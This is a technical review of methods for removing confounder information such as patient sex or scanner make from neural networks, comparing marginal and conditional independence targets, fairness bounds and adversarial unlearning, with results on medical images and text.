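# Removing confounder information from neural networks: methods, assumptions and results on new populations

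## What goes wrong when a network learns a confounder?

A neural network trained to recognise a disease from images may also learn the patient's sex or age, or the make of the scanner, because these were correlated with the diagnosis in the training images. Its predictions get worse at a hospital where the correlations are different. Confounder removal methods, which are often studied in medicine, try to delete this unwanted information from the network while keeping the signs of disease.

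Suppose a network is trained to classify brain MRI scans as Alzheimer's disease or normal ageing. The scan is the input, X, and the diagnosis is the task label, Y (1 for disease, 0 for none). Most of the network turns the millions of values in a scan into a much shorter list of numbers, typically some hundreds or a few thousand, called the representation, R. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of disease. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights in both parts to make the average error on the training scans as low as possible. The network can lower that error by using signs of brain shrinkage, but also by using any trace of the patient's sex if most of the Alzheimer's patients in the training set are women. The training procedure does not distinguish between the two.

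Sex is then a confounder, C, meaning a variable that leaves traces in X and is correlated with Y in the training data, but should not affect the prediction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several confounders that earlier studies had found in medical images, including the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on the skin, and chest drains. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on them will detect the condition in treated patients but miss it in untreated ones.

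Such a flaw stays hidden as long as the test patients resemble the training patients. It appears on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different population or process than the training data. An early OOD test in radiology, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to measure how well networks generalized from one hospital system to another.

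Poor performance at a new hospital does not show that a confounder is to blame, because the new hospital differs from the old one in many ways. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a confounder on Alzheimer's classification. They built training sets in which one sex supplied most of the Alzheimer's scans and the other most of the healthy ones, and test sets with the pairing reversed, while keeping the overall share of Alzheimer's patients the same as in a baseline set. Performance dropped markedly from the baseline, more for the Alzheimer's class than for the healthy one. The drop was smaller when they used race instead of sex, but the data included too few Black patients to create an equally strong imbalance.

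### Confounding shift

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, named this kind of change confounding shift. It occurs when C influences both X and Y, and P(Y | C), the frequency of the label at each value of the confounder, differs between training and use. Their example is a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. In the training data, 90% of women and 50% of men smoke, so the classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as evidence of smoking. This inference is sound for the training population but misleading in one where 10% of women and 50% of men smoke. The shift may come from a real change over time or from an accidental pattern in a small training set.

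Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, put a number on it, for a label and a confounder that each take two values. The shift ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid C=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid C=0)}$$

and confounding shift means that α in use differs from α in training. A value of 1 means no association. With women as C = 1, the smoking example moves from α = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to α = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

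In the smoking example, if half the users are women, the overall share of smokers also falls from 70% to 30%, and that alone can alter a classifier's score. Ding and colleagues therefore hold P(Y) and P(C) fixed between training and test and vary only α. Their task was to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, and the confounder was the hospital each note came from. They trained the classifier at α = 0.33 and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. As α rose in the test data, the score fell gradually, by 0.028 to 0.044 per unit of log α with one standard text representation.

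### Readable is not the same as used

A confounder can do this damage only if the network's predictions depend on it. Many studies instead test a weaker condition, whether the confounder C can be predicted from the network's representation. Researchers freeze the representation and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict C from it instead of Y. The probe's performance is called the decodability of C and is usually reported as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

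Confounders such as sex and race can often be decoded very accurately from a network's representations. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to the second-to-last layer of CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that had never received demographic labels. On 480 balanced X-rays, the probe identified women with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race from the same images. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) decoded sex from three newer encoders (networks used only for their representations) at 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00. Other kinds of image carry less demographic information. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports 0.64 for sex from photographs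 of the back of the eye, against 0.98 or more from chest X-rays.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether 24 patient attributes could be decoded from the representations of six models and whether linear classifiers for ten X-ray findings relied on them. For each attribute, they used linear regression to predict the representation from the attribute, subtracted that prediction, trained a new linear classifier for the finding on the remainder, and measured how far its AUROC fell. Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The drops were larger when the attribute and the finding were more strongly associated in the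 data. The size of the log odds ratio between the two accounted for about half of the variation in the drops, and decodability added almost nothing to that.

The results of Kim and colleagues do not rule out harm from sex as a confounder. Their data came from one hospital, where sex had little to do with these ten findings, and they measured only what a linear classifier uses. When Achara and colleagues made sex highly informative about the diagnosis, their networks came to depend on it. In one of their two sex experiments, the brain regions that gained importance under biased training were largely those that mattered to a network trained to recognise sex (a rank correlation of 0.85 with one architecture and 0.66 with the other). The two studies are consistent if a network's use of C depends on the training data as well as on the representation, so that the network can exploit C when C is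 readable and also helps to predict Y.

### How the bias gets into the data

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, call a dataset unbiased if the traces of C don't help predict Y once the features caused by the disease are known. They derive three basic ways a dataset can fail this condition. In describing them, we use D for the disease itself, because the label Y may be wrong.

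- **Presentation.** The disease looks different across groups: P(disease features | D, C) varies with C. Doctors may, for instance, diagnose one sex later, so that the same condition looks more severe on its X-rays.
- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group: P(D | C) varies with C. A chest X-ray collection may simply contain more sick men than sick women.
- **Annotation.** The same disease gets a different label: P(Y | D, C) varies with C. In an example from Jones and Glocker, a language model extracts the labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately for reports in some languages than in others.

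The shift ratio α reflects only some of these differences. A difference in prevalence changes α directly, and so does a difference in annotation. If two groups are equally ill but the labels miss a quarter of the sick people in group 1, α drops from 1 to 0.75. A difference in presentation can leave α at exactly 1, so anyone who checks only the label frequencies will miss it.

Jones and Glocker tested the effect of that annotation error on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute. They relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained on the result, and tested against the correct labels. Where a classifier predicted group membership with an AUROC below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as membership became easier to predict. Their explanation is that a network that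 cannot distinguish the groups has to apply one rule to both, so the correct labels in one group largely make up for the errors in the other.

None of the three is necessarily an error to correct. Some diseases are more common in one sex for physiological reasons, and it may be reasonable for a diagnostic model to use that difference. Jones and colleagues point out that someone who knows the field has to decide which associations are spurious.

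### A worked example

The harm from relying on a confounder, and from removing it, is easiest to see when a difference in prevalence later reverses. Suppose there are 1,200 training patients, 600 women (C = 1) and 600 men (C = 0). Half of all the patients are ill, and the rate of illness is five times as high in women as in men (α = 5). Because the groups are equal in size, the two rates must add up to 1, so they are 5/6 and 1/6, which means 500 women and 100 men are ill. *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for experiments on text. Y and C are balanced, and models are trained at α = 5 or 0.2 and tested at the reciprocal.

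Let the network read C perfectly, and give it one real sign of disease, T, which matches Y in 75% of cases whatever the patient's sex. The training set then looks like this:

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the sign | 375 | 25 | ill |
| Women without the sign | 125 | 75 | ill |
| Men with the sign | 75 | 125 | healthy |
| Men without the sign | 25 | 375 | healthy |

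A woman without the sign (T) is still more likely to be ill than healthy. The odds of illness for women are 5 to 1, and the missing sign divides them by 3, which leaves 5 to 3. By the same arithmetic, the odds are 5 to 3 that a man with the sign is healthy. The best guess is therefore "ill" for every woman and "healthy" for every man, whatever the value of T. Guessing from sex (C) alone is right for 500 women and 500 men, or 83% of the 1,200 people. Guessing from T alone is right for 900, or 75%, so ordinary training favors C.

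Suppose the network is then used in a population with α = 1/5, where 100 women and 500 men are ill. The rule is right about only the 100 ill women and the 100 healthy men, or 200 of 1,200 people (17%). T is still right for 75%, because its link to the disease does not pass through sex. AUROC changes similarly. A network that outputs the correct training probabilities falls from 0.90 to 0.24, even though it uses T to rank patients within each sex, while T alone stays at 0.75.

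When Y and C are balanced, the rule that follows C has accuracy α/(1 + α), which is also the rate of illness among women. This equals 3/4, the accuracy without C, at α = 3. Removing C therefore improves accuracy only if α is below 3 in the population where the network is used, and the training data cannot establish that. Removal lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points if that population resembles the training set, and raises it by 25 points at α = 1 and by 58 points at α = 1/5.

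The effect of removing C also depends on T. If the sign were right 90% of the time, its odds of 9 to 1 would outweigh the 5 to 1 from sex, so the best guess would follow T from the start and removing C would change no diagnosis. Real networks often have good task features and only imprecise information about the confounder, which probably helps explain why the decline Ding and colleagues measured was so gentle.

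The example also shows why "remove C" needs a more exact definition. In the training set, 400 of the 600 women have the sign, compared with 200 of the 600 men, simply because more of the women are ill. A probe given only T would therefore predict a patient's sex correctly two times in three. Marginal independence (R ⊥ C) rules out even this much information about sex, while conditional independence (R ⊥ C | Y) permits it.

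Whatever the target, designers can remove information during training, from the finished representation, or from the weights. Removal during training is usually adversarial: a second network learns to predict C from R, and the main network learns to make it fail. Askari and Golnari instead edited the finished representation. They left their encoders unchanged and applied LEACE, a formula that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the chosen attributes on the data used to fit LEACE. Task arithmetic edits the weights by training a copy of the network to predict C, measuring how much each weight changed, and subtracting a multiple of that change from the diagnostic network. Sheng and colleagues adapt this method to short learned prompts.

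## Should every trace of the confounder go, or only what the label does not explain?

In the worked example, the sign T carries information about sex only because more of the women are ill. Removing every trace of sex would therefore damage T, but removing only the information about sex that the diagnosis does not explain would leave T intact.

Removing every trace means marginal independence:

$$P(R \mid C=c) = P(R) \quad \text{for every } c$$

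Removing only what the label leaves unexplained means conditional independence:

$$P(R \mid Y=y,\, C=c) = P(R \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } c$$

Marginal independence may look like a stricter version of the same demand, but with a yes-or-no label a useful representation can satisfy both only if illness is equally common in the two groups. Write π₁ and π₀ for the prevalence, P(Y=1 | C), among women and men, and suppose that conditional independence holds. Each group is then a mixture of the same two populations, ill and healthy, in different proportions, so the groups differ by

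$$P(R \mid C=1) - P(R \mid C=0) = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,\big[P(R \mid Y=1) - P(R \mid Y=0)\big]$$

Marginal independence requires this difference to be zero, so either the prevalences are equal (α = 1), or R has the same distribution in ill and healthy patients and is useless for diagnosis. Linear erasure cannot reach both targets either, by the same arithmetic applied to averages. For T, the difference is (5/6 − 1/6) × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/3.

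### Equal positive rates or equal error rates

The final layer receives only R, so any independence that holds for R also holds for the layer's predictions. Let Ŷ be the network's yes-or-no diagnosis. Under marginal independence, P(Ŷ=1 | C) is the same for both groups, so the network diagnoses equal shares of women and men as ill. Under conditional independence, both groups have the same true positive rate (the share of ill people the network detects) and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags).

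Researchers in algorithmic fairness, where C is usually sex or race and the worry is discrimination, call equal positive rates "demographic parity" and equal error rates "equalized odds". Much of the theory below comes from that field.

Independence of R is a stronger condition than either property requires. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that a network can have equal rates at its chosen decision threshold even when R differs between the groups.

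### The minimum error under marginal independence

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any predictor with equal positive rates. Let e₁ and e₀ be the shares of women and men whom the network misdiagnoses. Within a group, the share that the network calls ill can differ from the share that is ill only through mistakes, since each false positive raises it and each false negative lowers it. The difference is therefore at most the group's error. If both groups have the same positive rate q, the triangle inequality gives

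$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \;\le\; |\pi_0 - q| + |q - \pi_1| \;\le\; e_0 + e_1$$

At least one group must have an error rate of half the prevalence gap or more. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this limit. The sum of the two groups' error rates also gives them equal weight whatever their size, so a small group may account for most of it while overall accuracy still looks good.

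In the worked example the prevalences are 5/6 and 1/6, so marginal independence requires e₀ + e₁ to be at least 2/3. Because the groups are equal in size, the overall error is then at least 1/3 and accuracy is at most 67%. T is wrong for 25% of women and 25% of men, a sum of only 1/2, so marginal independence rules it out. But T satisfies conditional independence. It appears in 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy in both sexes, so it carries no information about sex beyond what the label explains.

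Even 67% is optimistic, because a network could reach it only by making no false positives among women and no false negatives among men. A rule that uses only T and sex, and has equal positive rates for men and women, gets at most 725 of the 1,200 patients right (60%). One rule that reaches 725 diagnoses illness in all 200 men with the sign, but in only a random half of the 400 women with it. It misses 62.5% of the ill women and 25% of the ill men. It also has to use the patient's sex, because a rule based on T alone could equalize the positive rates only by ignoring T.

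### Tests on census records and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues measured what happens when a method comes close to each target. They used five tabular datasets and two tasks from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. To widen the prevalence gap, they deleted half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. Their main method was fair normalizing flows, which transform each group's data so that the transformed data follow nearly the same distribution across groups, either overall or within each label. They did 1,800 runs on the tabular data, varying the strength of the constraint, the input features, the network size, the prevalences and the random seed, and another 60 runs on the X-rays.

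The table shows the results after they deleted half of the positive cases. Each cell gives the AUROC for the task, then the gap between the groups' error rates.

| Data | Prevalence gap | Ordinary training | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, high-level occupation | 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.03 |
| Adult, high income | 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.08 |
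| Communities and Crime, high violent crime | 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit, default | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.04 |
| Chest X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.02 |
| Chest X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data, which cover 60,420 people, with sex as the confounder. Enforcing marginal independence cut the gap in positive rates from 0.30 to 0.01, as intended, but it also lowered AUROC by 0.19 and made the error-rate gap six times as large. Enforcing conditional independence kept AUROC and the error-rate gap close to their values under ordinary training.

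How much conditional independence improves on ordinary training is less certain. An appendix to the same paper lists results for each random seed, and those for conditional independence do not average to the figures above. For the Dutch data, the appendix gives an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 and an error-rate gap of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary training. For Adult, it gives a gap above 0.4, compared with 0.08 in the main results. The appendix and main results agree for marginal independence, so the evidence that it does damage is stronger.

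Marginal independence did lower the error-rate gap in the X-ray results, but the prevalence gaps there were small enough for the bound to allow this. The removal was also incomplete, since a probe could still decode sex with an AUROC above 0.6. At a medium strength, the marginal constraint brought the error-rate gap down to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, about as low as the conditional constraint brought it at any setting. Near full strength, the gap rose again to 0.05. Plausibly, mild removal corrects the network's excessive reliance on sex, and further removal starts to distort the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of success with marginal methods came from incomplete removal.

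In practice, error under marginal independence can be well above the theoretical minimum. In the Dutch data at its natural prevalences, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.70, while the minimum was 0.30, the difference in prevalence between the groups.

### When prevalence changes

All the results in the table come from test data with the same prevalences as the training data. The two targets behave differently under confounding shift. Suppose the disease becomes more common in women but still looks the same in each sex, so that P(X | Y, C) stays fixed. The network computes R from X, so P(R | Y, C) stays fixed too. Conditional independence therefore still holds if it held before the shift.

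Marginal independence has no such protection. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's positive rate as

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid C=c) = \pi_c\,\mathrm{TPR}_c + (1-\pi_c)\,\mathrm{FPR}_c$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, which do not change. When the prevalence in a group moves, its positive rate moves by that amount times (TPR − FPR). They prove that a classifier can keep equal positive rates under two different sets of prevalences in only two cases. Either it is uninformative in every group (TPR = FPR), or the changes in the two groups happen to cancel:

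$$(\pi_0' - \pi_0)(\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_0) = (\pi_1' - \pi_1)(\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_1)$$

Consider a rule that flags all men with the sign and half of the women with it. At α = 5, it flags 200 women and 200 men as ill. At α = 1/5, where the association is reversed, it flags 100 women and 400 men. Its accuracy there is 77%, slightly better than T's 75%, because it flags a smaller share of the women with the sign and few women in that population are ill. At α = 1, its accuracy is only 69%. Marginal independence overcorrects, which improves accuracy only if the association reverses strongly enough.

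Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on data with equal prevalences and then made the prevalences differ in the test data. The marginal method's positive-rate gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the conditional method's error-rate gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

Stable error rates also mean a stable average loss, provided that the overall share of ill patients does not change. Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove this in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* by splitting the loss into four parts, one for each combination of Y and C. Under conditional independence, the loss on ill women equals the loss on ill men, and likewise for the healthy, so the average loss does not depend on the mix of women and men in either group. They also show that the best predictor with a stable loss satisfies conditional independence and violates marginal independence in every population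 where Y and C are associated. Their proof assumes that the disease and the confounder both shape the image, that the network can recover the features carrying the effect of the disease, and that the training data have overlap.

The test used pneumonia in CheXpert, with sex as the confounder. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, an α of about 17. Ordinary training gave the best AUROC on test data with a similar association between sex and pneumonia, but its AUROC fell quickly as that association weakened or reversed. A penalty for marginal dependence overcorrected. The penalty for conditional dependence performed worse than the theory predicts, probably because it compares women and men separately within each label, which leaves few images per comparison in a batch of 64.

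The variant that performed best on the populations most different from the training data first reweights the training images so that the diagnosis Y and the confounder C are no longer associated, then imposes marginal independence. After reweighting, the diagnosis is equally common at every value of C, so the marginal constraint no longer conflicts with predicting the diagnosis.

### What conditional independence costs

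A representation that satisfies conditional independence cannot also give well-calibrated risks for each group, unless the prevalences are equal or the prediction is perfect. If a score is calibrated, 75% of the patients given a risk of 75% are ill. In the worked example, 450 of the 600 patients with the sign T are ill, so a network that uses only T should give each of them a risk of 75%. But 94% of the women with the sign are ill and only 38% of the men, so the score is much too low for these women and much too high for these men.

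Parikh and colleagues measured this as the difference between the groups in average prediction error, counting over- and underestimates with opposite signs. On the Adult data, the difference was 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.15 with conditional independence and 0.23 with marginal independence. On the edema X-rays, the figures were 0.01, 0.07 and 0.10, in the same order. A hospital that knows its own prevalence in each sex could correct the predicted risks afterwards, but they would then depend on sex again. Ordinary training can have the same problem, because its predicted risks reflect the training prevalences and become wrong for each group when those change.

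The other drawback comes from the differences in presentation described earlier. If most ill women have advanced disease and most ill men have early disease, a representation that includes severity also carries information about sex among the ill, which conditional independence does not allow. To meet the constraint, the network has to give some women with advanced disease the same R as men with early disease. These patients then get the same score, so a doctor who uses it to decide whom to treat first cannot tell them apart. The problem arises because a yes-or-no label does not distinguish differences in severity from irrelevant traces of sex. Recording the stage of the disease in the label would avoid this, because the constraint would then compare only patients at the same stage.

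### Why the direction of cause matters

So far the argument favors conditional independence, but it assumed that the disease shapes the image. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a more direct idea of what it means to ignore a confounder. Let X(c) be the input that would have arisen if the confounder had been c and everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to C if

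$$f(X(c)) = f(X(c')) \quad \text{for all } c, c'$$

apart from cases with probability zero. Nobody can observe the same patient's scan with a different sex, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive which independence such a predictor must show in ordinary data. The answer depends on whether Y causes X, as a disease changes a scan, or X causes Y, as the text of a product review earns it "helpful" votes. It also depends on why Y and C are associated. They may have a common cause, or the data collection may have selected cases by both Y and C. Their theorem covers three situations:

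- **Y causes X.** An invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ C | Y.
- **X causes Y, with no selection on Y and C.** Y and C may have a common cause. An invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ C.
- **X causes Y, with no common cause of Y and C.** There may be selection. If the association is also "purely spurious", an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ C | Y. Purely spurious means that, given C and the part of X that C does not affect, the rest of X adds nothing about Y.

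All three rest on the idea that an invariant predictor can use only the part of X that C does not affect. In a brain scan, that part is linked to the patient's sex only through the disease, so the link disappears among patients with the same diagnosis. In the review example, let C be the sentiment of the review and let the type of product influence both sentiment and votes. Clear writing is then marginally independent of sentiment, but the two are linked among reviews with the same number of votes. A badly written review with many votes probably concerned a type of product whose reviews get many votes anyway. The type of product also predicts sentiment, so it would be wrong to require conditional independence in this case.

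Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty on either marginal or conditional dependence. In one experiment, they marked common words in a way that correlated with the review's score, then swapped the marks. The score causes the text here, so conditional independence is the appropriate target. As few as 1.4% of the predicted labels changed after the swap with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty, which had to be strong enough to reduce accuracy to achieve that. In another experiment where the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment. When they predicted helpfulness, which the text causes, the marginal penalty, not the conditional one, made accuracy more stable across populations.

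They also prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is still the best invariant predictor in a new population, provided that the causal structure and P(Y) are the same and only the common cause or the selection has changed. If Y causes X, no other condition is needed. If X causes Y, the association must be purely spurious and must come from selection alone or from a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, the effect of that cause on Y must also add to the effect of the part of X that C does not influence. A predictor that is not invariant may still do better, since the invariant predictor may discard information that C influences but that would have helped in every population.

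Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that no single independence constraint can suit every dataset. They trained classifiers on photographs of toys whose category affected the lighting, so the correct constraint was independence conditional on the label. On new data, accuracy was 65.5% with ordinary training, 72.7% with marginal independence and 79.7% with conditional independence. Conditioning on the source of each image as well as the label raised accuracy to 85.4%, because different sources contained different toys. Marginal independence, the wrong constraint here, beat ordinary training only when its weight was well chosen, and accuracy fell below 40% as they increased the weight.

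A predictor can satisfy the right independence and still not be invariant to changes in C. Suppose a feature equals C when a fair coin lands heads and the opposite of C when it lands tails. The feature is statistically independent of C, yet changing C would flip it for every patient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences limits how often changing C would change a yes-or-no prediction. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that C does not affect, so if C affects every input, the predictor must be constant. This is discouraging for chest X-rays, where sex influences much of the image. Conditional independence is still worth having there, because it is enough to give the stable error rates without invariance for each patient.

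In medicine, it can be hard to decide whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Makar and D'Amour treat pneumonia as a cause of the X-ray, which is reasonable if the label records the disease. But many X-ray labels come from a radiologist's report on the image, and in that sense the image causes the label. If radiologists also miss the disease more often in one sex, the label has measurement error that depends on C. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that under measurement error, counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is equivalent to equal positive rates, whereas under selection on the label it is equivalent to equal error rates. With mislabelled data, marginal independence may also add less error than the bound suggests, because the bound counts every disagreement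 with the recorded label as an error, even where the label is wrong.

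## How is a confounder removed during training?

Ordinary training minimises only the task loss, L_Y, which is the average error in predicting the label, so there is no reason to expect it to produce either kind of independence. To encourage independence, designers can train a second network to detect the confounder, add a penalty based on how strongly R depends on C, or insert a layer that subtracts the part of R that C predicts. All three methods need recorded values of C for training cases.

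### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which receives R and learns to predict C. Let L_C be the adversary's average error. The adversary adjusts its weights to make L_C small, while the layers that compute R adjust theirs to make

$$L_Y - \lambda L_C$$

small. These layers therefore keep what helps the diagnosis and discard what helps the adversary, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. If training succeeds, even the best adversary can only guess C from how common each value is.

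*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do this. Networks learn by sending gradients backwards from the loss, which show how a change in each weight would alter it. A gradient reversal layer sits between R and the adversary. It leaves R unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard training software can handle both goals at once. With step size μ, each weight θ in the layers that compute R changes as follows:

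$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed this into the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). They had labelled data from one population and only unlabelled inputs from another, so C recorded which population an input came from. Their justification was an earlier theorem, which says (leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow) that

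$$\text{error in the new population} \;\le\; \text{error in the old one} + d + \beta$$

Here d measures how well a classifier can use R to tell the two populations apart, and β is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both populations. The adversary reduces d. For the theorem to apply, the adversary must be able to represent every rule that the task classifier can. Otherwise R could differ between the populations in a way that changes diagnoses but that the adversary cannot detect.

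Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The new population was the same pair of crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN got all of them right.

In this example, each population had equal numbers of the two classes. In practice, prevalence usually differs between two hospitals, and DANN trains R toward marginal independence. By Zhao and Gordon's limit, if R is marginally independent, any classifier that uses it has errors in the two populations that add up to at least the difference in prevalence. So β is at least that large, and reducing d to zero no longer guarantees a low error.

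There is a related objection in *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey of the field. A single adversary aligns the two populations as wholes and ignores the clusters within them, so it may match ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at another. A conditional form of the method avoids this by giving each label its own adversary:

$$L_Y - \lambda\left(L_{C \mid Y=1} + L_{C \mid Y=0}\right)$$

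One adversary is trained to distinguish ill women from ill men, and the other to distinguish healthy women from healthy men. Differences in prevalence between the sexes can't be used for either task, so the goal becomes conditional independence, meaning that the features are independent of sex given disease status. But every case now needs a task label, so the method can't use the unlabelled data that DANN was designed for, and each adversary has fewer cases to learn from.

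Gradient reversal can also fail to remove confounder information. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a DANN-style network on brain scans from two sources. Its adversary ended up identifying the source correctly only 7.2% of the time, so reversing its predictions would identify the source 92.8% of the time. Gradient reversal favours an R that makes the adversary wrong, but the confounder is removed only if the adversary is unable to distinguish the sources from R.

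### A confusion loss

Dinsdale and colleagues therefore replaced the reversed gradient with a loss that is lowest when the adversary is uncertain. For each batch of scans, they take three steps:

1. Update the feature layers and the final layer to reduce the task loss, averaged within each scanner first so that the largest dataset does not dominate.
2. Hold R fixed and train the adversary to recognise the scanner.
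3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the feature layers to reduce the confusion loss.

If p_ik is the probability that the adversary assigns to scanner k for scan i, with n scans and K scanners, the confusion loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_{ik}$$

The loss is lowest when the adversary gives every scanner the same probability, 1/K. Before the cycle starts, the adversary is trained until it recognises scanners well, because its later failure is informative only if it could recognise them at first.

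The method was tested on predicting healthy people's ages from brain MRI scans. The training scans came from three datasets, UK Biobank (5,508 scans), OASIS (813) and Whitehall II (452), each of which used a different scanner. After ordinary training, a classifier could identify the scanner from R 96% of the time. After unlearning, its accuracy was 34%, compared with 33% for guessing. Unlearning raised the average error in predicted age from 3.24 to 3.38 years on Biobank, but lowered it from 4.19 to 3.90 on OASIS and from 2.89 to 2.56 on Whitehall.

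Most of the gain on the two smaller datasets came from the first step, averaging the loss by scanner. Without any unlearning, this step gave errors of 3.90 years on OASIS and 2.62 years on Whitehall. The table makes the same comparison for scanners that were not used in training, showing the error in years on each dataset after training on the other two.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Loss averaged by scanner | With unlearning |
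|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

Unlearning made a large difference only for Biobank. That result is doubtful because the mean error and its standard deviation both match, to two decimals, those of the network trained on all 5,508 Biobank scans. It may be a copying error. In the other two rows, unlearning seems to add little benefit beyond that of the averaged loss.

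Unlearning helped much more when the scanner was associated with age. Dinsdale and colleagues discarded training scans until the age ranges of Biobank and OASIS overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years, and tested on people of all ages. With a 10-year overlap, the errors on Biobank and OASIS were 9.66 and 13.6 years with ordinary training, and 4.20 and 4.29 years with unlearning on all the training scans. They fell to 3.93 and 4.04 years when steps 2 and 3 used only people in the age range that both datasets covered. Scanner and age are less strongly associated within that range, so unlearning the scanner is less likely to remove real signs of ageing. Restricting the age range therefore moves the training objective from marginal independence towards conditional independence given age.

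The same restriction was essential for removing both sex and scanner information when 80% of the people under 65 in the training data were women and 80% of those over 65 were men. Unlearning on everyone made the training loss explode after about five passes through the data. The errors rose from 3.45 and 4.85 years to 5.25 and 5.62, and a classifier could still identify the scanner every time. Unlearning on a subset with the same sex ratio at every age gave errors of 3.53 and 4.53 years, and classifiers did only slightly better than guessing at identifying scanner and sex.

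Where the adversary is attached also matters, because it constrains only the layer it reads, and information can reach the prediction by another route. Dinsdale and colleagues tested two positions in a U-Net, a network that labels the tissue in each part of a scan and has connections that bypass its most compressed layer. When they attached the adversary to that layer, the scanner could still be decoded with 100% accuracy at the end of the network. When they attached it to the last layer before the output, accuracy fell to 51%, with no loss in the quality of the tissue labels.

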